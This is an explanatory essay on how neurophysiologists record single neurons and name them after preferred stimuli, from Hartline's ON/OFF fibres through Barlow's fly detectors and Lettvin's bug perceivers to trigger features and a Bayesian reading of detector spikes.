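# From Bug Detectors to Grandmother Cells: Naming Neurons by the Stimuli They Prefer

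## How a neuron's response is recorded and how the neuron gets a name

Physiologists name many neurons in the visual system after the things those neurons respond to. They speak of bug detectors in the frog, bar and edge cells in the cat, and hand and face cells in the monkey. They have chosen such names since the 1950s, usually by showing an animal a series of shapes, recording from a single neuron, and finding which shape made it respond most. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now name the units in those networks in much the same way. The names are handy, and they imply a good deal of theory about how a brain or a network represents the world. To judge a name, it helps to know both what the experimenter measured and what they chose to show.

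### Spikes and electrodes

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid around it. *From End to End*, a review of recording methods, explains that when the neuron fires, this voltage becomes positive for about a thousandth of a second and then recovers. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the neuron's output fibre to other cells.

A neuron's spikes are all much the same size, and a brighter light makes them come faster. The American physiologist H. Keffer Hartline found this in the horseshoe crab, whose long optic nerve separates easily into single fibres. Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, dates the first attempts to 1931. Hartline (1942), in *The Neural Mechanisms of Vision*, prints the records, which show uniform pulses at every light intensity, closer together under stronger light. Physiologists therefore nearly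 always use a neuron's "response" to mean the number of spikes, or the number per second.

Most recording today uses a microelectrode, a wire or glass tube with a tip fine enough to sit beside a single cell. The tip normally stays outside the neuron and picks up only a faint trace of each spike. According to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, the trace measures between 0.1 and 1 millivolt right next to the cell and loses nearly two thirds of its size with every 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of distance. One electrode may pick up spikes from several neurons. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, spikes from neurons within about 50 micrometres of the tip are large enough for an analyst to tell them apart by size and shape. From there to about 140 micrometres, spikes can be detected but not matched to individual neurons, and beyond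 that they can't be distinguished from the noise.

A neuron that hardly ever fires can escape notice even when it lies close to the electrode's tip. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* raises this problem about modern recordings. Decades earlier, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats, acknowledged in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959) that they might have missed many quiet cells. The neurons studied long enough to be named are therefore probably those that fire a lot anyway, or that fire to something the experimenter happened to try.

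### From the eye to the cortex

Light entering the eye falls on the rods and cones of the retina, which pass signals through a layer of connecting neurons to the retinal ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog has about a million rods and cones but only half a million ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell also receives signals from many thousands of rods and cones, so the optic nerve can hardly carry a point-by-point copy of the image.

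The frog's optic nerve runs to the tectum, a structure on the roof of the midbrain. Mammals have a counterpart of the tectum, but the most important route here runs from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, which Rockefeller University's *Twenty-Four Visits to Stockholm* describes as a relay station, and then to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Further cortical areas follow. In monkeys and other primates, the inferotemporal cortex comes late in the series, and neurons there respond to complex shapes, hands and faces. Neurons later in the route generally have more elaborate names, but the frog's bug detectors are an exception because they are in the eye itself.

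### Hartline's receptive field

The first names were ON, OFF and ON-OFF, which Hartline coined for frog ganglion cells in work of 1938 and 1940 (reprinted by Rockefeller University Press in 1974). Microelectrodes for the retina did not yet exist, so Hartline cut open a frog's eye, lifted thin bundles of ganglion-cell fibres off the surface of the retina and split them with needles and scissors until only one fibre still fired. Most attempts failed, and a bundle that worked seldom lasted more than an hour or two.

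The stimulus was a light, switched on and then off, and the fibres answered it in three ways:

- **ON fibres**, fewer than 20 per cent of the total, gave a burst of spikes when the light came on and then fired steadily for as long as it shone.
- **ON-OFF fibres**, at least half, gave a short burst at the start and another at the end, with silence in between.
- **OFF fibres**, about 30 per cent, did nothing until the light went out. Then they fired vigorously, sometimes for many seconds.

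When Hartline changed the brightness, let the eye adapt to darkness or even cut off its oxygen, a fibre's response grew or shrank but stayed the same type. There were intermediate cases, though, and in the foreword to the Rockefeller University Press volume Hartline conceded that the retina holds many types those first experiments had missed.

Each fibre responded only when light fell on one particular patch of the retina, which Hartline called the fibre's receptive field. Each point on the retina receives light from a fixed direction, so physiologists also use the term for the matching region of the visual field, where a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. Most receptive fields in the frog, when mapped with a spot of light a twentieth of a millimetre wide, were roughly circular and about a millimetre across.

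The outline of a receptive field depends on the spot of light used to map it. In one ON-OFF fibre, dimming the spot a hundredfold shrank the field to a much smaller area at its centre, and dimming it another tenfold eliminated the response. Hartline therefore insisted that any description of a receptive field state the spot's size and brightness and the eye's state of adaptation. An ON-OFF fibre that stayed silent under a steady spot also fired a burst when the spot moved a few thousandths of a millimetre.

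In 1953 Stephen Kuffler found that a cat's ganglion cells have a central region that responds to light coming on and a surrounding ring that responds to light going off, or the reverse. The two regions oppose each other, so a spot of light that just fills the centre excites the cell more than light spread over the whole field.

### The naming procedure

Put schematically, a physiologist who wants to name a neuron goes through six steps.

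1. Choose a set of stimuli, preferably ones that differ in a single variable such as width or orientation.
2. Present each stimulus several times within the receptive field, since the same stimulus rarely gives the same count twice.
3. Count the spikes in a fixed period and take the average for each stimulus.
4. Plot the averages against the variable. The result is a tuning curve.
5. Find the peak of the curve. The stimulus at the peak is the preferred stimulus.
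6. Name the neuron after it.

Suppose someone shows a frog dark discs of five widths while recording from one of its ganglion cells. Each disc appears ten times, for one second each time. The figures below are invented. Widths are in degrees of visual angle, where one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

| Width of disc | Average spikes in one second |
|---|---|
| 1° | 6 |
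| 2° | 21 |
| 4° | 14 |
| 8° | 5 |
| 16° | 2 |

If the cell also fires twice a second with no disc in view, the widest disc has no measurable effect. The curve peaks at 2°, so a 2° dark disc is the preferred stimulus. A cautious physiologist might call this a small-spot cell, while a bolder one, knowing that frogs eat flies, might call it a fly detector. The first name more or less restates the table, but the second adds a claim about what the cell does for the frog that the measurements don't test. The first five steps are measurement, but the sixth is a contested inference.

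A neuron's preferred stimulus is the one that drew the strongest response among those tested. In this example, an untested 3° disc might have produced 25 spikes, and nobody tried a white disc, a square, or two discs side by side. After finding the best stimulus, Lettvin and colleagues also looked for the aspect of it that kept the fibre firing while everything else varied.

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cortical cell in a cat while they centred a slit of light, 1° by 8°, on the cell's receptive field and rotated it step by step. A horizontal slit had no effect. As the slit neared the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. The same cell responded weakly to a 1° spot in the middle of its field and not at all to an 8° spot that covered the whole field, so a physiologist who used only round spots would have taken it for a weakly responsive cell.

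Hubel and Wiesel's practice was also looser than the six steps. When small spots of light drew too little response to map a cell's receptive field, they varied the size, shape and orientation of the light until the cell fired clearly. The "set of stimuli" was whatever they had tried by that point.

### Why experimenters used spots, bars and gratings

An experimenter builds an artificial stimulus from a few controlled variables. A spot of light has little more than a position, a diameter, a brightness and a duration. If the response changes when only the diameter has changed, the diameter is the likely cause. Vision scientists later adopted gratings, patterns of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly along one direction, for a similar reason. Mollon (1977) notes in *Neural Analysis* that gratings were mathematically the simplest spatial stimulus available.

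Simple stimuli are also easy to repeat. Hartline set the spot's position with micrometer screws and its brightness with calibrated filters, and still saw thresholds drift from one trial to the next. If the stimulus had also varied, nobody could have told whether a change in threshold came from the cell or the stimulus.

Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that he and Wiesel made light spots by sliding small metal plates with holes in them into a slot, as in a slide projector. For a dark spot, they glued a black dot to a piece of glass. At one stage their only head holder pointed the cat's face at the ceiling, so they hung bed sheets from the overhead pipes and projected onto those. They recorded from one cell during this period for nine hours. For the first three or four, it responded to nothing they showed it. It finally responded to the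 faint shadow cast by the edge of a glass slide, which they had not intended as a stimulus.

In an interview for The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light*, Wiesel credited the tungsten electrode, which Hubel had developed, with making it possible to keep recording from a healthy cell for hours. Even so, Hubel and Wiesel thoroughly examined only forty-five of the several hundred cells in their 1959 study, spending two to nine hours on each.

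Such a session can cover only a small part of the possible range of stimuli. Suppose the invented disc experiment varied six properties instead of one: width, shape, contrast, speed, direction and position. Five values of each would make 15,625 combinations, and presenting every combination ten times, at two seconds per presentation, would take about 87 hours. The physiologist therefore has to leave out nearly all of them, and has to choose which ones before recording any spikes.

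Lettvin and colleagues made the same point about their frogs. They argued that moving patterns have too many independent variables to test case by case. Studying curvature alone would mean trying at least every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways. They preferred to describe each kind of fibre by the quality it seemed to detect. A name based on that quality stands in for the many tuning curves that nobody has time to measure.

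### What a natural stimulus adds

A natural stimulus is an image, film or real scene like those the animal meets outside the laboratory. It differs from a disc on a grey screen in three ways. The scene is cluttered, so a fly appears among stems and shadows, many of them about as dark as the fly. The whole scene may move, because a turn of the animal's head or eyes sweeps everything across the retina together. Several variables also change together. As an insect comes closer, it grows larger in the image and crosses the visual field faster, and its contrast changes with the background, so an experimenter cannot attribute a change in firing to any single variable.

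Hartline showed that a neuron's response to a scene need not be the sum of its responses to the parts. He divided most of an OFF fibre's receptive field into 25 small squares and lit each in turn. Only two squares drew any response, a single spike each. Lighting the nine central squares together drew at least six spikes, and lighting all 25 drew eighteen, although the sixteen outer squares had produced none when lit one at a time. In Kuffler's cells, adding the separate responses would instead overestimate the combined response, because light on the surround cancels part of the response to light on the centre.

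The extrapolation sometimes works. Mollon points out that for one class of cell in V1, a map made with small flashing spots is enough to predict the response to a stationary bar or edge. But a bar on a blank screen is still much simpler than a natural scene, such as a hedge.

Lettvin and colleagues tested a type of frog fibre that fires to small dark moving objects under somewhat more natural conditions. They waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1° wide, across the picture, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the response disappeared. The result supports a name like "bug detector", since the fibre ignored the clutter and the motion of the whole scene. However, the test used only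 one photograph, waved by hand, and an object moved by a magnet rather than a live insect.

A neuron's name can depend heavily on how the neuron was tested. Hartline switched lights on and off and found ON-OFF fibres. Lettvin and colleagues moved objects across the visual field, found the same fibres and called them moving-edge detectors. Both names fit the experiments, but they suggest different jobs. Neither experiment shows how the fibres respond in natural conditions, such as when a frog sits by a pond with reeds moving in the wind.

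All the later names depend on whether a name based on the tested stimuli also describes the cell's responses to other stimuli. A cell named for a small dark disc should fire when the disc is a beetle in moving grass, and stay quiet when there is only the moving grass.

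## The frog's fly detectors and bug perceivers, 1953 to 1959

The best-known animal names for neurons come from the frog's retina. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that one of Hartline's three types of ganglion cell acted as a fly detector. Six years later Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that they were tempted to call certain cells bug perceivers. The two names refer to different cells and are based on very different experiments.

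### Barlow's fly detectors

For *Summation and Inhibition in the Frog's Retina*, Barlow removed the retina from a frog's eye and recorded from its ganglion cells to learn how a cell combines the light from different parts of its receptive field. He shone a circular patch of light on the retina, found the smallest increase in brightness that made the cell respond, and repeated this with patches of other sizes (described in Enroth-Cugell and Robson, 1966). If a cell adds up the light, a larger patch can be dimmer and still make it respond, until the patch covers the whole field. If a larger patch has to be brighter, then light on the outer part must be counteracting the effect of light in the middle.

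As Lettvin and colleagues summarise Barlow's results, OFF cells added the effects of darkening different parts of their field, so darkening the edge strengthened the response to darkening the centre, though less so further from the centre. ON-OFF cells subtracted the effect of light at the far edge, so turning on a light there greatly reduced the response to a light at the centre. The same opposition appeared when the lights went off. This outer region is now called an inhibitory surround, and Kuffler described one in the cat in the same year. Barlow also noticed that ON-OFF cells were extremely sensitive to movement.

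The surround makes an ON-OFF cell selective for size. A dark object that just fits the centre changes the light there but not in the surround, so the cell fires. A cloud that dims the whole field changes the light in both regions, and the two effects largely cancel. The effective size was roughly that of a fly within a frog's striking distance. Barlow found it hard to avoid concluding that the cells were matched to flies and acted as fly detectors. He drew part of his inspiration from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied how very simple stimuli can trigger a whole behaviour. Herring gull chicks, for instance, peck at any long, bill-shaped rod with a red spot near the tip. A cell that fired to fly-sized spots might trigger a frog's behaviour in a similar way.

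Barlow's guess that the cells detect flies is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. He had matched the size of a receptive field to the size of a fly, but the angle a fly fills depends on its distance. A fly 7 millimetres long covers about 8° at 5 centimetres and about 3° at 13 centimetres, so cells with quite different receptive fields could all match the size of a fly. The experiment also couldn't connect the cells to feeding, because the retina had been removed from the frog.

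### Lettvin's case against spots of light

The MIT group started from the cells that Hartline and Barlow had described. On that account, OFF cells signal where a blurred version of the image has darkened, and ON cells where it has brightened. Lettvin and colleagues wondered why a frog would need two complementary copies of the image, both so blurry, and why it would have such a fine mosaic of rods and cones if the optic nerve then discarded the detail.

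They suspected that the spot of light was partly to blame. A cell that fires to a spot may be responding to its brightness, size or contrast, or to the shape and curvature of its edge, so laws worked out with small spots could be true but misleading. They compared the physiologist to someone trying to crack the code of a man who watches clouds and reports them to a weather station. Someone who can see the same sky will soon work out the code, but flashing lights at the man to see what he reports will certainly fail, because his code has no words for flashes.

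Lettvin and colleagues planned to show the frog as wide a range of things as they could, such as food, things it would flee from, and geometrical figures, both still and moving, and then look for what the effective stimuli had in common. Critics of feature detectors often object that physiologists tested cells only on simple shapes against blank screens. Lettvin and colleagues made much the same objection in 1959, and a photograph of flowers and grass was one of their answers to it.

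Their findings were narrower than planned. Most come from dark discs, squares and strips on a plain background, and none describes a response to anything the frog would flee from.

### The frog and the hemisphere

The experimenters used leopard frogs whose eyes, unlike Barlow's retina, were intact and in place. They opened a small flap of bone and put an electrode into either the optic nerve or the tectum, where the nerve's fibres end. They stretched the frog out on a cork platform under moist cloth, a position in which a frog stops trying to move. Its eye faced the inside of a matte grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches (36 centimetres) across. Every point on the surface was about 18 centimetres from the eye, so one degree of visual angle covered about 3 millimetres. Objects on the inner surface carried small magnets, and the experimenters moved them by sliding a larger magnet over the outside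 by hand.

A frog suits this arrangement because its eyes, unlike human eyes, don't follow objects. While the frog was still, an object's image moved across its retina only when the experimenter moved the object.

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues judged responses mainly by listening to the spikes over a loudspeaker and didn't plot tuning curves. In *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, a follow-up published in 1961, they describe this practice and explain that they took records only to illustrate their papers. Recording everything early on had made them standardise the method too soon. They were looking for the events that produced the greatest and the least response, and exact counts mattered little for that. Listening let them try many stimuli quickly, but it also means that the boundaries between "good", "little" and "no" response in their papers depend largely on the experimenters'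 judgement by ear.

### Four kinds of fibre

Lettvin and colleagues divided their results into four groups, which they called operations on the image. The fibres in each group cover the whole retina. The table gives receptive field sizes from the 1959 paper and the 1961 follow-up, which revised some of them.

| Name in 1959 | Field in 1959 | Field in 1961 | What makes the fibre fire | Hartline's type |
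|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detector | about 2° | 2–4° | A sharp edge, moving or stopped | ON |
| Net convexity detector | 7° in one example | 3–5° | A small dark object that moves or has just moved | None |
| Moving-edge detector | about 12° | 7–11° | Any visible edge, while it moves | ON-OFF |
| Net dimming detector | about 15° | about 15° | Darkening anywhere in the field | OFF |

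Lettvin and colleagues found that the contrast detectors, Hartline's ON fibres, did not respond to a change in the general lighting. They fired when an object's sharp edge lay in the receptive field, whether the object was lighter or darker than its background. A well-focused spot of light also has a sharp edge, so Hartline's spots had made these fibres fire without showing that they were responding to the edge.

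The MIT laboratory had made a similar mistake. Lettvin had earlier described "centrifugal" fibres, which seemed to fire when a spot of light moved outwards from the centre of the field. In *Neurophysiology*, a progress report that came before the famous paper, McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues wrote that these fibres were dimming detectors. They responded because the centre got darker as the spot left it. The name referred to the direction of movement only because the fibres had been tested with a moving spot.

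The same progress report lists three operations, called edging, center nulling and blobbing, and has no separate class of convexity detector. Lettvin and Maturana, who wrote its section on frog vision, took some of these terms from a machine that Oliver Selfridge had built to recognise letters. They expected to split the edging group in two, and had done so by 1959.

Although the number of classes changed, the best evidence that the experimenters had not imposed them is that the fibres are arranged by class in the tectum. Fibres from all parts of the retina lie jumbled together in the optic nerve, but in the tectum they separate into four layers, one for each operation, with the contrast detectors nearest the surface and the dimming detectors deepest. Each layer holds a complete map of the retina, and the four maps line up. Lettvin and colleagues also cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and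 waited about three months for the fibres to grow back. The regrown fibres returned to the correct layers without mixing.

The line between contrast and convexity detectors is less firm. Their layers lie close together, and Lettvin and colleagues found intermediate fibres, such as convexity detectors that responded well to very slightly curved edges. The two groups make up about 97 per cent of the optic nerve, and their fibres are thin, slow and without the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction. The moving-edge and dimming detectors, Barlow's ON-OFF and OFF cells, make up the other 3 per cent.

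### What the convexity detectors respond to

Lettvin and colleagues thought the convexity detectors the most remarkable cells in the optic nerve. Brightening or dimming the room has no effect on such a fibre. It fires when an object 3° wide or smaller passes through the field, and it stops when the object leaves. If the object enters and stays, the fibre goes on firing for a long time. A tenth of a second of darkness ends this firing for good, even though the object is still there afterwards. The experimenters called this erasure. A contrast detector starts firing again after a pause when the light returns.

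The response depends heavily on the shape of the object's edge. The straight edge of a dark object produces no response, whether it crosses the field or stops inside it. In a fibre with a field about 7° wide, a dark square 8° on each side had no effect when it entered side first but produced a good response when it entered corner first. The square's size and darkness were the same both times, so the difference must lie in the shape of the leading edge. The word "convexity" comes from this observation. The response grows as the dark object's outline becomes more sharply curved, and it peaks when the object is about half as wide as the receptive field. Much smaller objects, down to a twentieth of a degree, can still produce sustained firing once they stop, although the response to their passage weakens below about 1°.

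Jerky motion produces a stronger response than smooth motion, provided the jerks come more than half a second apart. Even a shift that the experimenters could barely see markedly increased the firing. The object has to be darker than its background, but how much darker makes little difference. A disc with a very dark centre that fades gradually into grey produces a much weaker response than a uniform disc only slightly darker than its surroundings. Light objects produce almost no response unless they stand out enough to cast a faint shadow at the edge.

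Lettvin and colleagues said earlier physiologists had missed the cells because they used a stationary spot of light on a dark ground, which has the wrong contrast and doesn't move.

The fibre responded to the photograph of flowers and grass only when a fly-sized object moved separately across it. The same paper describes a simpler test with patterns of dots or checks. When the experimenters moved a whole pattern across the field, the fibre responded little or not at all, but when one dot moved differently from the others, the fibre responded as if that dot were moving alone. The response depends on one small thing moving relative to the things around it. The dots show that the result isn't peculiar to one photograph, and they suggest that the fibre doesn't work by recognising grass and discounting it.

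A cluster of two or three spots moving together also drew a weaker response than a single spot made by merging them, so the response did not depend only on the amount of dark area.

### The naming rule

The 1959 paper ends with an explicit rule for naming. Lettvin and colleagues took each fibre to measure how much a stimulus contains of whatever quality excites the fibre most, "naming that quality". Under this rule, a net convexity detector measures an amount of convexity, so some objects make it fire strongly and others weakly. The definition doesn't require a detector to give a yes-or-no answer, although the word tends to suggest one.

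The rule leads from the experiments only as far as "net convexity". To get from there to bugs, the authors added what they knew about frogs' behaviour. A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat. The best stimulus for the fibre is a dark object, smaller than the receptive field, that enters, stops and then moves about now and again. This is also a fair description of an insect within reach. The fibre's sustained firing fits the frog's behaviour too, since a frog remembers a moving thing for as long as it stays in view and nothing distracts the frog.

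Lettvin and colleagues were cautious in their conclusion, writing that they had been "tempted" to call the convexity detectors bug perceivers and asking rhetorically whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug. The phrase "bug perceivers" appears only once, on the last page, and elsewhere the cells are called convexity detectors. The summary at the head of the original printing adds that "our interpretation applies only to the frog". They were more careful still in the 1961 follow-up, where they called the cells "movement-gated, dark convex boundary detectors" and stressed that neither the anatomy nor the receptive-field operations were the same in mammals, or even in other amphibians.

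The evidence that the fibre detects bugs is indirect. The frog's leaping shows that it treats small moving things as food, and the recordings show that the fibre responds to small moving things. Nobody recorded from the fibre while a frog hunted, because these frogs lay motionless under a cloth. The name is also awkward because frogs leap at dangled meat, which shows that they don't distinguish insects from other things of the right size that move in the right way. Whether such a cell signals flies or only small dark things became a matter of dispute, and physiologists later tested the cells on prey and films of natural scenes.

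The same authors also described neurons in the tectum that receive signals from these fibres. They called one group "newness" neurons. A newness neuron fires when an object crosses its field, but stays silent if the object repeats the same path within five to ten seconds. It still fires if the second path is at right angles to the first. They called another group "sameness" neurons. A sameness neuron covers nearly the whole visual field and begins responding to a small dark object at some point as the object moves, then fires each time it jerks or turns. When two objects were present, some of these cells seemed to follow one and disregard the other. The authors found it embarrassing to describe single cells in words usually kept for animals, and said that the descriptions might be too naturalistic. The names described what a watchful frog might do, and they matched the measurements less closely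 than the names for the optic nerve fibres had.

### Two cells with nearly the same name

The moving-edge detectors are the ON-OFF cells under another name, so they are also Barlow's fly detectors. The bug perceivers are convexity detectors, a class Barlow had not described.

Moving-edge detectors and convexity detectors respond differently. A moving-edge detector fires to a light object on a dark ground as well as to a dark one on a light ground. Its response depends strongly on the speed of the edge but, over a wide range, little on its length. If the object is wider than about 5°, the fibre fires once for the front edge and again for the back. It stops firing when the object stops. A large pale leaf blowing past would presumably set off Barlow's fly detector, but a fly that had landed and stayed still would not. A convexity detector should not respond to the leaf but should continue firing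 to the fly.

An insect's name is clearly better justified for the convexity detector than for Barlow's fly detector. Barlow based his proposal on the size of a spot and the presence of a surround. It looks weak beside the later results for moving edges, but it was a sensible reading of his measurements.

Teaching materials have since used the term "bug detectors" with much less hesitation. University of Edinburgh's *Inf1 CG, VMA lecture 3* applies it to the convexity cells, and NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* use it as a title, although they also quote the sentence about being tempted. Frog researchers have tended to keep the operational names. *Adaptation-Dependent Synchronous Activity Contributes to Receptive Field Size Change*, a study of bullfrogs, sorts ganglion cells into dimming, moving-edge, contrast and convexity detectors.

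### Barlow's second thoughts

Hartline told Barlow about the MIT claims around the time they appeared. Barlow recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that neither of them believed much of the claims at first. Hartline, who had studied sensitivity to movement, was especially surprised by the report that some ganglion cells responded to movement in one direction but not the other.

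Barlow was also surprised, and then he remembered some odd results. A few years earlier, he had read that a normal frog turns to follow a moving scene only to the right when it sees with its left eye, and only to the left when it sees with its right. He tested ON-OFF units to see whether the ganglion cells in each eye responded only to movement in the direction the frog follows with that eye, but they also responded to movement in other directions. Some seemed to prefer one direction, but usually not the one the hypothesis required, so he counted them as evidence against it and paid them little further attention. The apparatus made it hard to move a stimulus smoothly in several directions, and only once or twice was the difference between directions large enough that he would later have accepted it as real.

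Barlow also blamed a preoccupation with how cells pick out faint signals from noise, which meant measuring responses to amounts of light. This preoccupation came from Barlow's view that the hard part of recognising a pattern was to avoid responding by accident to stimuli that share some of its features. Barlow was explaining a missed discovery at least ten years later, so the account may be neater than the events. Still, it shows how a result can be in the data without being recognised as a finding, since Barlow had the right cells and had occasionally seen the right response but was looking for a different pattern.

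Barlow became fully convinced only after he and R. M. Hill found such cells in the rabbit, in work published in 1963. Barlow and Levick (1965) call these cells directionally selective and report that they fire vigorously when an object crosses the receptive field in one direction and hardly or not at all when it goes the other way. They add that a map of the field made with stationary spots, showing where light coming on or going off makes the cell fire, does not reveal which direction the cell prefers. This strongly supports the warning from MIT about spots of light, because even a careful map made with stationary spots would miss the cell's most distinctive property.

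By 1964 Barlow, Hill and W. R. Levick largely agreed with Lettvin about how the retina works, but not about what to call its cells. Near the end of their paper on the rabbit's retina, they noted how closely their views matched the MIT group's but added that they did not "feel happy with the names" of the units. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* reprints the sentence. Barlow himself had proposed "fly detectors" in 1953. The 1964 paper called the rabbit cells "directionally selective", which describes how a cell responds to movement and leaves open what the animal uses it for.

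## What calling a neuron a detector claims

By 1964 Barlow had stopped naming cells after insects, but he still held that each sensory neuron is specialised to signal some specific pattern, which he called the neuron's trigger feature. This term keeps most of the theory behind "fly detector".

### Trigger features

In the 1969 paper, Barlow gives movement in a particular direction as an example of a trigger feature. A detector is a neuron whose firing signals that a particular thing is present, so a detector of leftward movement is a neuron whose trigger feature is leftward movement.

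The terms "detector" and "trigger feature" both imply more than "preferred stimulus" does. Almost any neuron has a preferred stimulus, because something in the test set has to produce the strongest response. A trigger feature also has to explain why the neuron stays silent when other things are in view, which Barlow thought was the harder part.

He compared several kinds of wiring that might achieve it. Hubel and Wiesel had suggested that a cortical cell receives signals from a chosen subset of earlier cells and fires well only when many of them are active together. Such a cell would respond well to a whole bar but poorly to part of one. In Barlow and Levick's scheme for the rabbit's retina, an intermediate neuron vetoes the ganglion cell's response by inhibiting it when the stimulus lacks part of the trigger feature, such as the right direction of movement. The ganglion cell fires if any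 of its exciting inputs is active and none of its vetoing inputs is.

A cell's trigger feature should also stay the same when other properties of the stimulus change. Levick moved a spot of light back and forth across the receptive field of a rabbit ganglion cell while varying the brightness of the spot and of the background. The cell preferred the same direction every time, even when the spot was darker than the background. This is good evidence that "directionally selective" describes the cell and not just its response in one experiment.

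However, the same movement produced more spikes against a brighter background. Barlow admitted that his logical scheme could not represent this, because it treats every neuron as either on or off.

### Graded firing as a measure of certainty

Barlow's suggestion was that the strength of the response signals how certain it is that the trigger feature is present. He worked this out for an idealised ON unit, whose trigger feature is an increase in light. Light arrives in separate packets called quanta, and their number varies at random even when the lamp is steady, so a high count may be luck. The calculation is the one a statistician uses for a significance test:

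1. Assume that the trigger feature is absent, so the light has not increased.
2. Find the probability, p, of getting a count at least as high as the actual one on that assumption.
3. Take −log p as the measure of certainty. It grows as chance becomes a less likely explanation.

Suppose a steady light delivers 10 quanta on average in some short period, and then 15 arrive. A steady light would produce 15 or more about 8 times in 100, so −log p is about 1.1 (using logarithms to base 10). If the average is 100 and 150 arrive, −log p is about 5.7, because a steady light would produce 150 or more only about twice in a million. Both counts are 50% above average, but the second is far stronger evidence that the light has brightened, so an ideal unit should fire harder in response to it. Barlow conceded that the logarithm was an arbitrary choice, but it is convenient for combining evidence. The probabilities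 of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and neurons can add their inputs.

Barlow and Levick then measured real ON and OFF cells in the cat. They let each cell adapt to a steady light, changed the brightness at the centre of its receptive field for 1.28 seconds, and counted the extra spikes. The curves roughly resembled the calculated ones, though a main difference was that the real cells levelled off at about 100 spikes a second. The resemblance only modestly supports the proposal, since a cell that signalled only the size of the change would also fire more to bigger changes. The proposal still matters for the meaning of "detector", because it allows a detector to give weak and strong responses without the weak ones being mistakes. In 1972 Barlow made trigger features part of a general doctrine about single neurons and perception.

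"Certainty" is a slightly misleading word for −log p, because p is the probability of the evidence if the feature is absent, not the probability that the feature is absent given the evidence. Barlow knew this, and used the example of walking through a dark house towards a swing door. Whether to put out a hand depends partly on what you can see, but also on how often the door is shut and how much worse it is to walk into a closed door than to reach out for an open one. Barlow wanted the eyes to supply only the probability of what they have received if the door is closed and if it is open, leaving something later in the brain to add the rest.

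### What a spike means when bugs are rare

The missing information can matter a great deal. Suppose a cell fires to 90 per cent of bugs and 2 per cent of other moving things. Its sensitivity, the share of bugs it responds to, is 90 per cent, and its specificity, the share of other moving things it doesn't respond to, is 98 per cent. Most physiologists would probably call it a bug detector.

To find how often a spike from this cell means a bug, one needs Bayes' rule, where the upright line reads "given":

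P(bug | spike) = P(spike | bug) × P(bug) ÷ [P(spike | bug) × P(bug) + P(spike | other) × P(other)]

The numerator counts the spikes that bugs cause, and the denominator counts all the spikes. If half of the objects in a laboratory test are bugs, then bugs cause 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5), or 98 per cent, of the spikes. If only 1 in 200 moving things at the pond is a bug, then bugs cause 0.9 × 0.005 ÷ (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995), or 18 per cent, of the spikes.

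| | Laboratory: half are bugs | Pond: 1 in 200 is a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 5,000 | 50 |
| Other moving things | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| Bugs that make the cell fire | 4,500 | 45 |
| Other things that make it fire | 100 | 199 |
| Share of responses that bugs cause | 4,500 of 4,600 (98%) | 45 of 244 (18%) |

The cell is the same in both columns, but the pond has so many leaves, ripples and seeds that the 2 per cent that make it fire outnumber the bugs. For nine out of ten spikes there to be responses to bugs, the cell could respond to only about 1 in 2,000 of the other things. Few physiologists show a cell enough stimuli to check that. If the true false-alarm rate were 2 per cent, someone who tried 100 objects that weren't bugs would still have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms.

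A detector whose signals are right 18 per cent of the time may still serve a frog well. If a bug provides ten times the energy that a snap uses, 100 snaps bring in about 18 bugs, or enough energy for about 180 snaps. As Barlow pointed out, how accurate a signal needs to be depends on what the animal stands to gain or lose.

Graded firing also helps. Suppose 30 per cent of bugs draw a burst of ten spikes or more, and only 1 in 2,000 other things does. At the pond, about 75 per cent of bursts would then come from bugs, but the frog would miss most bugs if it waited for bursts. A second cell of the same quality would help even more if the two cells made their mistakes independently. When both fired, the chance of a bug would be 91 per cent. In practice, the same seed would probably fool two cells that respond to small dark things.

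### From the best stimulus to the name

The invented example assumed that the cell responds to bugs as such, and asked how reliably. A physiologist at the electrode has to work out what the cell responds to in the first place. Set out as an argument, the usual reasoning runs:

1. Of the stimuli tested, this one excites the cell most.
2. What it shares with the other effective stimuli is quality Q.
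3. So the cell signals Q.

The opening premise covers only the stimuli tested, and it can be wrong even about those, because responses vary from trial to trial. Suppose a cell has no preference and fires an average of 10 spikes to each of fifty stimuli. If the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution and each stimulus is shown once, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one stimulus will evoke 17 or more spikes. A physiologist who picks that stimulus as the cell's favorite has mistaken chance variation for a preference. Repeating the trials guards against this error but takes time that could be used to test new stimuli.

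Premise 2 is more troublesome, because many qualities can fit the same results. Suppose a cell responds to a moving black disc, a moving black square and a dead fly on a wire, but not to a large black card or a white disc. Q could be "small and dark", "dark with a sharply curved edge", "a local drop in brightness that travels" or "insect". A good experiment can separate some of these, as when Lettvin and colleagues moved the same square into the field side first and then corner first. But an experiment can rule out only the qualities someone has thought of, as Lettvin's misnamed "centrifugal" fibres showed.

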